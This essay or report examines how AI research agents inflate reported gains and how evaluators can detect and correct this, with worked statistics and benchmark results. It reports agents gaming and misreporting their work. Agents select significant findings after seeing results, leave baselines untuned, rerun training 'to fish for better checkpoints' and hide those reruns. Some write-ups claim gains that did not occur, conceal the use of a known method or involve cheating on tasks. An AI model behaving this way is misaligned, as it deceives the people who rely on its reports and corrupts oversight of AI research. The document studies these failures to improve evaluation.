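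*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts. Sonnet 4.6 behaved much as before. 13 of the 18 agents told to oppose immigration reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 told to favour it reported a significant positive one. But with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

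Even so, newer models may not report results neutrally. In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured at two points in time. The researchers let agents explore the data freely and asked them for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study.

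Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant finding on 54% of the datasets, Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%, and all of these findings were false. If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time, so most of these models must also have searched through subgroups or different versions of the regression. Luna's chosen analyses gave a false positive only 4 to 6% of the time when the researchers ran them on new simulated data. The analyses were therefore valid, and nearly all of the error came from selecting them after seeing the results.

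The prompt did ask for something compelling, and an agent could honestly present an exploratory finding as a lead worth following up. The agents often corrected for the number of tests they had run. Sol, Sonnet and Opus did so for nearly all their significant findings, and in their reports they counted a median of 312 to 378 tests. But no agent gave the corrected p-value as its headline number. Depending on the model, only 7 to 25% of the reports with a significant finding mentioned the corrected value in the opening, and 31 to 85% gave no concrete reason there to doubt the finding.

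The corrections are also unreliable, because an agent counts only the tests it ran, not the ones it would have run on other data. On a real dataset about the minimum wage, Sol counted 26 tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers reran Sol on random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. A correction that varies this much can remove a real effect or keep a false one, depending on the run.

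Agents don't always select significant results, even when asked to. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding in the minimum wage data, Sonnet 5.5 explicitly declined to lead with it, and its choice of analysis did not measurably depend on the p-value. It sometimes recognised the famous study behind the data, but disguising the data made almost no difference. The same model reported false findings on 74% of the simulated trials, so its good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

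### Measuring how unusual a reported result is

The m-value, introduced earlier, measures where the reported analysis falls among the reasonable analyses an agent could have run, of which there may be hundreds. Unlike a p-value, which describes how the result of one analysis could vary with new data, the m-value describes how the result could vary with a different analysis of the same data.

Let *t*<sub>0</sub> be the reported result, *D* the data, *A* an analysis and *T*(*D*, *A*) the result of running that analysis on those data. Let Π be a probability distribution over plausible analyses. The two-sided m-value is

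$$m(t_0; \Pi) = 2 \min\left\{ \Pr_{A \sim \Pi}[T(D, A) \le t_0],\; \Pr_{A \sim \Pi}[T(D, A) \ge t_0] \right\}$$

The m-value is twice the share of plausible analyses that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. If researchers drew their analyses at random from Π, the m-value would be below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

Nobody can list every plausible analysis, so *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* uses agents to estimate the distribution. The procedure, called Agentic Bootstrap, worked as follows for the immigration question.

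1. A language model wrote descriptions of three researchers, one who favoured immigration, one who opposed it and one with no stated belief.
2. The researchers ran 20 agents with each description. Each agent carried out ten rounds of ten analyses, and the software recorded all of them, which gave about 6,000 in total.
3. They discarded analyses without a usable estimate and had AI reviewers check the rest for major errors. This left 4,392.
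4. They sorted the remaining results by size. The middle 95% of them form an interval that shows how much the answer depends on the choice of analysis.
5. They located the reported result in the sorted list and doubled the share of results at least as far out on its side.

The reference set cost about $100 and can be reused for any number of claims about the same question. The 95% interval of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Since a z-score beyond about 2 in either direction is significant, the same data could support a highly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Measured in effect size, the interval was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the usual margin of error left out most of the uncertainty.

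Among the human teams' significant results, 40% fell in the most extreme 5% of the reference set. Significant results are naturally more extreme, but only 16.7% of the agents' own significant results fell in that range. The researchers consider this gap consistent with substantial selective reporting. Part of it could also come from differences in method, since about 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and these can give unusual results even if nobody chose them for that reason.

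### A machine learning example

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method beats the usual one by 4 percentage points, and an evaluator wants to know how typical this lead is. The evaluator runs 30 agents on the same question. Ten read that the new method probably works, ten read that it probably doesn't, and ten read nothing about it. Each agent makes 20 comparisons with its own choice of dataset, metric, baseline and tuning budget, and the software records all 600.

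A reviewer then removes 200 comparisons with clear errors, such as training on test examples. In half of the remaining 400, the baseline runs on its default settings, and in the other half it is tuned. Leads of 4 points or more are much more common against the untuned baseline.

| Comparisons that count as plausible | Number | Lead of 4 points or more | m-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 31 | 0.155 |
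| Untuned baseline only | 200 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Tuned baseline only | 200 | 1 | 0.01 |

The reported lead is somewhat high but not remarkable if the evaluator accepts all 400 comparisons, and extremely unusual if only those with a tuned baseline count. The 0.01 is based on a single comparison, so it could easily have been 0 or 0.03, but the conclusion would be the same.

A new method can still be useful when the m-value is 0.01. The 200 comparisons with a tuned baseline might have a median lead of 2 points, with almost all of them positive. The method would then be better than its rival, though the agent would have exaggerated its lead. If the median lead were zero, there would be little reason to think the method helps at all. The evaluator needs to look at the whole distribution to tell these cases apart.

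Cost is a bigger obstacle in machine learning than in the social sciences. An agent can design and run a regression on survey data for about 1.6 cents. If each machine learning comparison needed $10 of computing, the 600 comparisons would cost $6,000, twice the model budget of an agent in the shadow evaluations. An evaluator could cut the cost with fewer comparisons or smaller models, but fewer comparisons make a small m-value less precise, and a different method may perform best on smaller models.

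### Who decides what is plausible

The m-value depends on who decides which analyses count. In Agentic Bootstrap, the people who write the prompt decide which choices the agents should vary, the model's habits also shape the analyses, and the reviewer decides which results to keep. Gunsilius and colleagues object that assigning agents another belief could change the verdict. If some agents were told to oppose immigration very strongly, the reference set would probably contain more negative results, and a negative finding that had looked suspicious could look ordinary, even though neither the finding nor the data had changed.

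The m-value paper acknowledges that the measure has meaning only relative to a stated set of analyses. It also reports that when the set was rebuilt with GPT-5.4 instead of Sonnet 4.6, the two versions agreed on 93% of the decisions about which human results were extreme. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of the prompts and the review. If human experts often disagree about whether an analysis has a major error, different reviewers could leave quite different sets.

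A deeper problem is that the m-value reflects how often agents run an analysis, not how good the analysis is. Suppose 95% of the agents in the machine learning example had left the baseline untuned, as agents may well do when nobody asks them to tune it. A paper with a tuned baseline might then report a lead of 0.5 points and get a very small m-value, because almost all the other agents found a larger lead. The small m-value would make this result look suspicious, even though it is the most trustworthy one.

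For machine learning comparisons, it therefore seems better to have someone who knows the field define the set than to let the agents' habits define it. That person could list the acceptable datasets, metrics, baselines and minimum tuning before seeing any results, much as in preregistration, and the evaluator could then sample from the list. Specialists will disagree about some entries, but the evaluator can calculate the m-value under each version of the list. If a lead looks ordinary under every version, the disagreement doesn't matter. If the answer depends on whether an untuned baseline is acceptable, people can argue about that baseline directly.

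### Rerunning the agent on different data

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a list of plausible analyses. They rerun the original agent with the same prompt on many random parts of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis again. If it picks that analysis more often when the p-value is favourable, the result influenced the choice. They measure this with the ratio

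$$\lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{agent picks the analysis} \mid \text{its p-value is at most the reported one})}{\Pr(\text{agent picks the analysis})}$$

and multiply the reported p-value by it. An agent whose choice doesn't depend on the result has a ratio of 1, and its p-value stays the same.

In one test, researchers gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration data and a request from a pro-immigration think tank for its most compelling finding. The agent tried six measures of welfare support, which all gave negative estimates, and chose support for the unemployed because its estimate was the clearest (p = 0.012). The agent picked this analysis in 79 of 500 reruns on data where it looked at least as favourable, and in 32 of 500 reruns on other data. This gave a ratio of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the finding was still significant.

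The m-value of the same finding was 0.23, because about 12% of the plausible analyses gave a result at least as negative. The finding was fairly typical of what the data could show, although the agent had chosen it partly for its significance. A selectively reported finding can therefore have an ordinary m-value, and it may still be correct.

In simulated trials with no real effect, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%. It also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found a significant effect in 49.5% of cases, whereas the agents' chosen analyses would have found one in 67.9% of cases if run on new data.

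The method needs hundreds of reruns for a single claim, which is feasible for a regression but not for an agent that spends six days and thousands of dollars on one project. For a machine learning result, it is usually cheaper to repeat the reported comparison once on new test examples that weren't used to select it. A lead that was mostly luck will shrink or disappear, but one that came from an untuned baseline will remain.

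## How these choices distort measured research ability

If an evaluator judges an agent by the improvement it reports, any distortion in that number also distorts the evaluation. An evaluator who sees only a reported lead of 5 points can't tell whether the method really is 5 points better, or is 1 point better and benefited from a weak baseline, easy data and a lucky run.

### Splitting a reported gain

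Let *δ*(*B*, *q*) be the new method's average lead over many repetitions, where *B* is the baseline with its tuning budget and *q* is the metric and data. Write *B*<sub>0</sub> for the matched baseline and *q*<sub>0</sub> for the metric and data that the research question calls for. An agent that used *B* and *q* and reported a lead of *R* then has

$$\begin{aligned} R ={}& \delta(B_0, q_0) && \text{real improvement} \\ &+ [\delta(B, q_0) - \delta(B_0, q_0)] && \text{baseline's handicap} \\ &+ [\delta(B, q) - \delta(B, q_0)] && \text{advantage of the chosen metric and data} \\ &+ [R - \delta(B, q)] && \text{noise} \end{aligned}$$

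The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. The noise averages zero if the agent runs its method once and reports the result. If it runs the method several times and reports only the best result, the noise averages above zero, and the last term is selected noise.

An evaluator can measure the parts by undoing the agent's choices one at a time.

1. Repeat the reported comparison many times with new seeds and fresh test examples. The drop from the reported lead to the new average is the noise.
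2. Switch to the metric and data that the question calls for. Any further drop is the advantage the agent got from its own choice.
3. Give the baseline the same data, compute and tuning budget as the new method. The drop at this step is the handicap, and the lead that remains is the real improvement.

For two of the audio datasets mentioned earlier, tuning the baselines removed a handicap of roughly 23 points.

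The order of steps 2 and 3 can matter. An untuned baseline might lose 1 point on one dataset and 3 on another, so an evaluator who repairs the baseline first may get a different handicap. The real improvement and the sum of the two middle parts are the same in either order. Any part can be negative, for example when an agent tunes the baseline harder than its own method. If the agent's metric and the right one have different units, such as seconds and percentage points, the subtraction makes no sense, and the evaluator can only redo the comparison with the right metric.

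### How a candid agent loses

Suppose two agents work on the same question. The candid agent finds a method that is 3 points better than the baseline. It tries 20 settings for each method, uses suitable data and reports the average of five runs. The careless agent finds a method that is only 1 point better, but tries 20 settings for it and one for the baseline. It also picks datasets that happen to add 1.5 points to its method's lead, runs the final version with five seeds and keeps the best run. If scores vary by one point across settings and by another point across seeds, the earlier formula for the best of several tries gives the remaining entries.

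| Part of the reported gain (points) | Candid agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Baseline's handicap | 0 | 1.87 |
| Advantage of the chosen metric and data | 0 | 1.50 |
| Selected noise | 0 | 1.16 |
| Expected reported gain | 3.00 | 5.53 |

The careless agent reports nearly twice the gain for a method that is a third as good. Random variation between runs will sometimes reverse the order, but if the careless agent runs its baseline once, it will report the larger gain about nine times in ten.

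Partial checks remove only some of the distortion. Repeating the careless agent's comparison on fresh data removes the selected noise and leaves 4.37 points. If the evaluator also supplies the metric and the data, 2.87 points remain, and the two agents look about equally good. The candid agent is clearly ahead only when the baseline is also matched.

The same problem can affect comparisons between successive models. If a developer's next model learns to tune baselines properly, its reported gains will be smaller than its predecessor's, and a chart of those gains would make it look worse at research.

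### InnovationEval

Evaluators can avoid relying on an agent's own comparison by measuring its method against a human discovery. The research group Epoch AI did this in InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) summarise in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The agent has to invent a machine learning technique, and Epoch AI compares its gain with the gain from a recent technique in a human-written paper that the model has never seen.

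Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Post-training is the further training a model gets after pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of text. The human technique for this round was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

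Since Epoch AI supplied the baseline, neither agent could win by choosing a weak one. Its results are shares of the human gain:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline's score}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{baseline's score}}$$

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, Sol's method would have raised it to 53.5. But the method made training significantly slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope, the share fell to 15%, or a score of 51.5 in the same example.

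When two methods train for the same number of steps, the slower one gets more computing time, so adjusting for time corrects for the baseline's handicap. Sol may deserve some credit beyond 15%, because first implementations are often slow and an engineer might speed this one up later, but nobody has shown that a faster version exists. Owen and Bye also think even the small improvement came from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to, so the share that reflects a new idea may be close to zero.

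Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance at all, although the agent claimed that it had.

#### Reruns and write-ups

Both agents reran nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Owen and Bye excluded the resulting gains.

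Such gains can be large relative to the result. In the example where SDPO adds 10 points, suppose that scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point. The best of five runs of a useless method would then score 1.16 points too high on average, which is 12% of SDPO's gain and close to Sol's 15%. So when real progress is small, a result can still be misleading even if the baseline and metrics are fixed.

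Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them briefly for some metrics. Both write-ups described the agents' mechanisms in detail, although these did little. They also barely acknowledged existing work, even where the agent's reasoning showed that it had built on it. Owen and Bye concede that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but a reader would still have believed that the agents had invented something useful.

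#### Models that knew the answer

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models showed signs of having memorised its details, so the task no longer tested whether they could invent anything. It could still test whether they could make a known idea work.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method it derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented one change as its main novelty, although the change contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also reran Fable 5 and gave it the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result.

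Ranking these models by score alone would make GPT-6 Astra look the most inventive, although it probably scored highest because it remembered the answer best. The failure to match SDPO is more informative, because it suggests that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The 15% figure comes from one research problem, and it doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. Researchers seldom publish their failures, and Epoch AI picked a method that had worked. Most human projects with the same budget would presumably fall short of SDPO too. To compare agents with people, someone would have to give several human teams the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, then count the teams that found nothing.

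### When weak tests hide a good idea

Fable 5.1's decision to abandon SDPO shows how an evaluation can underestimate an agent. The method works, and the agent knew of it, but abandoned it after its own experiments came out negative. A bug or tests that were too small may have caused those results. Agents in the shadow evaluations also dropped ideas early, but nobody knows whether those ideas would have worked.

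An agent's measured success depends on how good its ideas are and how often the good ones pass its tests. Suppose two agents test 50 ideas each and 5% of the useless ideas pass by luck.

| | Inventive agent | Thorough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that really work | 20 | 10 |
| Chance that a test detects a working idea | 20% | 80% |
| Working ideas confirmed | 4 | 8 |
| Useless ideas that pass by luck | 1.5 | 2 |
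| Successes reported | 5.5 | 10 |

An evaluator who counts successes would rate the thorough agent almost twice as highly, even though the inventive agent has twice as many working ideas. With the thorough agent's tests, the inventive agent would confirm 16 working ideas instead of 4.

A low score can therefore come from a fault that is fairly easy to fix. An evaluator who takes the score as the limit of the model's ability may be surprised when better tools and instructions sharply raise the same model's score. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* report on the shadow evaluations, includes the view that tighter constraints on the agents would have solved some of their problems. It is unknown whether tighter constraints would have helped enough, since the instruction to explore for longer had little effect.

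Overestimation and underestimation don't cancel out, because they affect different methods. An agent that reruns a useless method and drops a good one will exaggerate the gain from the first and report none from the second.

### Finding, testing and persuading

A single score for research ability can mix together how often the agent finds better methods, how fairly it tests them, and how persuasively it writes about them.

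A reviewer's rating of a finished paper reflects both the writing and the experiments, so good writing can raise the rating when the experiments are weak. A reviewer who sees only the paper has little other evidence to check its claims. Zhang and colleagues, who had agents write 117 papers, concluded that their AI reviewer's scores "cannot be trusted in isolation".

A held-out evaluation comes closer to measuring the first quantity alone. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from different parts of language model development, such as choosing training data and making models run faster. The agent starts with a working baseline and a script for checking its progress, and has at most 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor. The evaluators then run the submitted method on a hidden test and calculate how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score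 it has closed. On one task the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that reaches 74% has closed 63 of the 89 percentage points, or 71% of the gap.

This design removes most of the careless agent's advantages. The evaluators choose the baseline and the metric, and rerun the baseline to see how much its score varies. They also average three attempts by each model instead of taking the best. The submission includes a written summary, but the score comes from the hidden test.

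GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of 13 models, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. These numbers aren't comparable with Sol's 15%, because RSI Bench divides by the distance to a theoretical best score, which may be unattainable, while InnovationEval divides by a gain that people had achieved.

A hidden test may also be so similar to the data the agent worked with that it can't show whether a method is useful elsewhere. *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, requires agents to show that an improvement carries over to other settings and scales.

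Fair testing still affects a held-out score, since an agent that misjudges its own methods will submit a worse one. But the score doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen a sensible metric or a strong baseline on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos 5 did better on 38 hard software tasks than an early version of its predecessor, and solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, METR (2026) saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

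One way to measure different research skills separately is to use separate tasks. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 with a contest to train a small language model quickly, an open-ended research task that ends in a report, and a test of conceptual argument. The contest has a clear target, so it mostly measures whether the agent can find improvements. The research task still measures finding, testing and writing together.

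An evaluator can also get two separate numbers from one project. The first is the gain on a held-out evaluation with a matched baseline, which measures what the agent found. The second is the difference between that gain and the agent's claim, which measures how far its testing and reporting went wrong. In the earlier example, the candid agent would get 3.00 and 0, and the careless agent 1.00 and 4.53. To measure persuasiveness, the evaluator could give readers two write-ups of the same experiments and ask how large they think the improvement is.

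### What forecasts of automated research need

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve itself most need a measure of how well agents find real improvements. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes the process as a loop in which more capable models provide more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable models. Only real improvements keep this loop going. If a company adopts a training method that only scored well by luck, its next model will be no better.

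How much fair testing matters depends on how much people still check. Suppose an agent claims ten improvements a month, two of which are real, and a person needs three days to check each claim. Finding the two real ones takes 30 days. If a more candid agent makes three claims and two are real, it takes nine. Under full automation, nobody checks and the agent's own tests determine what goes into the next model, so a forecast has to account for both how many real improvements the agent finds and how fairly it tests them. Forecasts don't need to measure how persuasively the agent writes, though persuasive writing that hides weak evidence makes checking slower.

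Much of the evidence that forecasters use measures something other than research ability. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) points out that they tend to extend trends in whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of tasks that a model can complete. It proposes a list of more than sixty research tasks at AI companies, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). The ratings are subjective, but the list would at least show which parts of research a rising benchmark score leaves out.

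Another approach is to measure the progress of a whole company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. This is compatible with the InnovationEval results, where Sol worked alone. People at a company can choose the questions and check the results, so an agent that is poor at testing its own ideas can still save a good researcher a lot of time.

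Outsiders can't check much of this estimate, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. As a rough cross-check, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) plots publicly known discoveries over time and finds a sharp acceleration for software vulnerabilities, some for mathematics, and nothing dramatic for optimisations. Companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret, so the optimisation result is only weak evidence against the estimate.

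#### METR's November update

METR's time horizon chart rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR added longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

One of the new tasks asks models to design evaluations, which requires deciding what to measure, on which data and against what standard. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These findings can both be true if the bar is lower than what METR would need for its own work. The models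 have evidently improved at this kind of choice, but they remain weaker at it than at tasks with checkable answers.

Similarly, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

The chart also depends on a human baseline, the time people need for each task. METR averages the times of successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

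A constant error matters less for a forecast than it may seem. If a chart overstates ability by a constant factor *k* and the true horizon doubles every *T* months, models reach a given level *T* log<sub>2</sub> *k* months later than the chart implies. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for the original chart, an error of 2.3 times would delay the date by about five months.

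The gap between benchmarks and real work may be much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons estimated from benchmarks, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data on real work and 41 times those in Google's. Some of the gap may come from how the companies define tasks and count successes, and people disagree about how to interpret it. If the gap stayed constant, even a factor of 33 would delay a forecast by only about 20 months. But Naam finds that it is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If so, the real doubling time is longer than the chart shows, and the error in a forecast grows the further ahead it extends.

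## Bias, habit, misjudgement or cheating

An evaluator can correct an inflated gain without knowing why the agent inflated it, but needs some idea of the cause to predict what the agent will do on its next project or to get it to do better.

Suppose an agent compares its method with a baseline from 2021, although a much stronger one appeared in 2024, and reports a lead of 5 points. The agent may have been biased toward good results, so that when it looked at both comparisons, the one it won seemed more sensible to report, perhaps without any intent to mislead. It may have followed a habit, such as taking the first baseline listed or the one most common in its training data, and would have done so whatever the results. It may have misjudged what counts as evidence and believed that beating a 2021 method shows an advance. Or it may have knowingly deceived readers, expecting them to object to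 the comparison and hiding the problem from them. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same choice.

Fabrication and reward hacking describe what an agent did, whereas these explanations describe why. Fabrication means reporting data or results that don't exist. The 5-point lead is real, so the agent in the example fabricated nothing. An invented number can also be an honest mistake, because language models sometimes make false statements without any sign of a plan to deceive. Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, which an agent could do by accident when it follows a default. Kirgis and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires deception, so it excludes an agent that picks a weak baseline out of habit.

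### Four tests and how they fail

An evaluator can reorder the options, change the results, check what the paper discloses and read the agent's stated reasons. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the first three tests.

| Explanation | Reorder the options | Change the results | Check the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward good results | Same choice | Choice follows the results | May or may not mention the alternatives |
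| Default | Choice may follow the order | Same choice | Probably gives no reason for the choice |
| Poor judgement | Same choice | Agent trusts weak results, good or bad | Presents weak evidence openly |
| Knowing deception | Same choice | Choice follows the results | Hides the alternatives |

Reordering the options is a good way to detect a default based on position. Luo and colleagues shuffled the list of datasets for every run, which revealed Agent Laboratory's habit of taking the first four. An agent can also default to a familiar name. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a coding agent was told to search for the newest version of a software library, but it skipped the search and installed an old version, presumably one it knew from training. Shuffling a list wouldn't reveal that habit, although giving the options neutral names might. An order effect also doesn't rule out a pull towards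 better results, since an agent can start with the first option and still abandon it when the results are disappointing.

Changing the results is the most direct test of whether they pull an agent's choices, but an agent can also have a good reason to choose differently when the results change. If a baseline suddenly scores below chance, a careful agent will suspect a bug and may drop the baseline. The agent may also notice that the data were altered. In early experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents saw that the altered data no longer matched the accompanying description and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The test also works only if the agent sometimes repeats its original choice. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna never returned to its original analysis in 640 reruns, so the test could not measure a pull in those trials.

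A pull towards a particular result can also affect an agent's conclusion without affecting its choice of analysis. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two coding agents told to pick the result closest to a hypothesis from among defensible approaches. The share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, which could easily be chance. However, one of the agents changed its verdicts, which an evaluator who looked only at the estimates would have missed.

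Changing the amount of evidence while keeping the result the same helps detect poor judgement. An agent that draws the same firm conclusion from 100 test examples as from 10,000 doesn't understand how much the smaller test can show. This method works whether or not the conclusion is flattering.

Disclosure is easier to check, but an omission doesn't prove that the agent was hiding something, because agents also forget. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, the coding agent made up its own hyperparameters for baselines instead of looking up the planned ones. When writing the paper, it relied on recent files and didn't go back to the early ones. An agent like that could leave out a failed comparison because it didn't reread the file that recorded it. Disclosure doesn't prove good judgement either, since an agent can describe a bad comparison accurately.

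#### Stated reasons

An agent's log often includes a reason for each choice, but the model generated that reason too, and it may not describe what caused the choice. The log may also omit some of the reasoning. Gunsilius and colleagues, for example, could read only summaries of the GPT models' internal reasoning.

The think-tank experiment shows how a stated reason can mislead. After its first regression, GPT-6-Luna wrote that trying the other measures of welfare support was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Yet the reruns showed that its choice of measure depended on the results. The remark may have been accurate about that one step, since the agent had decided at the start to look at all six measures, but it would be wrong as a description of the whole analysis.

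*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* gives another example. An agent had to combine an existing model with a planning method based on tree search, but training ran into time limits after 1% of the steps. The agent then replaced the planner with a much simpler method and described this as more efficient and in line with cutting-edge research. It more likely made the change because of the time limits than because of the state of the field.

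Admissions deserve more weight than excuses, because an agent has little to gain from a false admission. Fable 5 remarked that it was rerunning experiments to fish for better checkpoints, which is good evidence that it knew what it was doing. But evaluators can also misread logs. Kirgis and colleagues warn that they may have been quicker to notice failures they expected.

Testing an agent's stated reason is usually better than debating whether it is sincere. If an agent says it left out a 2024 baseline because the code wouldn't run, the evaluator can supply working code and restart the agent. If the agent then gives another reason for leaving the baseline out, it probably had a different motive, or a habit it can't report.

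### Can an agent cheat if no rule names the baseline?

One could argue that an agent can't cheat in its choice of baseline when the task is open-ended:

1. Cheating means breaking a rule to gain an advantage.
2. An open-ended task has no rule that names the baseline.
3. So an agent that chooses a weak baseline breaks no rule and isn't cheating.

The definition of cheating is reasonable if it includes unwritten rules. A student who copies from a neighbour is cheating even if the exam paper doesn't mention copying. The second premise is true by the definition of an open-ended task, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a rule can apply to the comparison without naming the baseline.

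A research report implies such a rule. Someone who reads that a method beats its rival by 5 points will assume that the rival had a reasonable chance of winning, since otherwise the result would hardly be worth reporting. An agent that reports such a lead benefits from that assumption. At least some agents evidently know what a fair comparison requires, because one called its own neural-network baseline "almost certainly broken".

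A defender of the argument could reply that this implied rule is too vague to break. Specialists disagree about which baseline is strongest and how much tuning it should get, so an agent can't know exactly what the rule requires. This defence works in close cases, such as a choice between two respectable baselines. It doesn't work for an agent that tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, and doesn't report it.

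Choosing a weak baseline is cheating only if the agent knowingly hides the weakness, so in close cases the agent can avoid cheating by disclosing what it did. The implied promise concerns what readers will believe, so an agent that writes "we did not tune the baseline" in a prominent place has kept it, even though the comparison is still weak. An agent that has never heard of the 2024 baseline hasn't cheated either, although its comparison is just as misleading.

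This also applies when the person who assigns the work wants a flattering result. A think tank that asks for a compelling finding knows that the agent will select one, but readers of the brief may not. Even if the request excuses the agent from looking for a balanced answer, those readers still need to know that the finding was selected.

Tasks with a fixed score have clearer rules, but whether an attempt is labelled as cheating still matters a lot. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tasks. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. A cheating rate therefore partly reflects the instructions, presumably even more so when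 the rule is only implied.

### Two identical tables

Two agents could submit the same table, in which a new method clearly beats one baseline on one dataset. One agent might have chosen the baseline before it had any results, while the other ran the method against five respectable baselines and reported only one, which the method clearly beat.

A reader learns from the agent's choice to report a comparison as well as from the two methods' scores in the table. The agent's reasons for printing the table don't change the scores, but the reader learns less from that choice if the agent had five chances to find a comparison to report.

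Suppose it is equally likely beforehand that the method is better than all five baselines or exactly as good as each of them. If it is better, a comparison shows a clear lead 80% of the time, and if not, 5% of the time. Assume also that each comparison uses fresh test examples, so that the results are independent. The early agent's table is then 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely if the method is better, which raises the probability that it is better from 50% to 94%. For the late agent, the ratio is

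$$\frac{1 - 0.2^5}{1 - 0.95^5} \approx 4.4$$

which gives a probability of only 82%. If the late agent had shown all five comparisons and the other four had no clear lead, the probability would be about 3%. So most of the damage comes from the missing comparisons, and choosing late would do little harm if the agent reported everything.

Even the order of events isn't what matters most. If the late agent would have reported the same baseline however the results came out, its table is as good as the early agent's. The evidence weakens once the choice depends on the results, as in the garden of forking paths. Gunsilius and colleagues give an example in which an agent reports an analysis with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is its p-value, and otherwise reports something else. If there is no real effect, *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the agent reports the analysis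 half the time. Among the reported results, the share with a p-value below 0.05 is

$$\frac{\int_0^{0.05}(1-t)\,dt}{\int_0^{1}(1-t)\,dt} = \frac{0.04875}{0.5} = 9.75\%$$

instead of 5%. A mild preference for good results almost doubles the rate of false findings, even though the agent doesn't always choose the best one.

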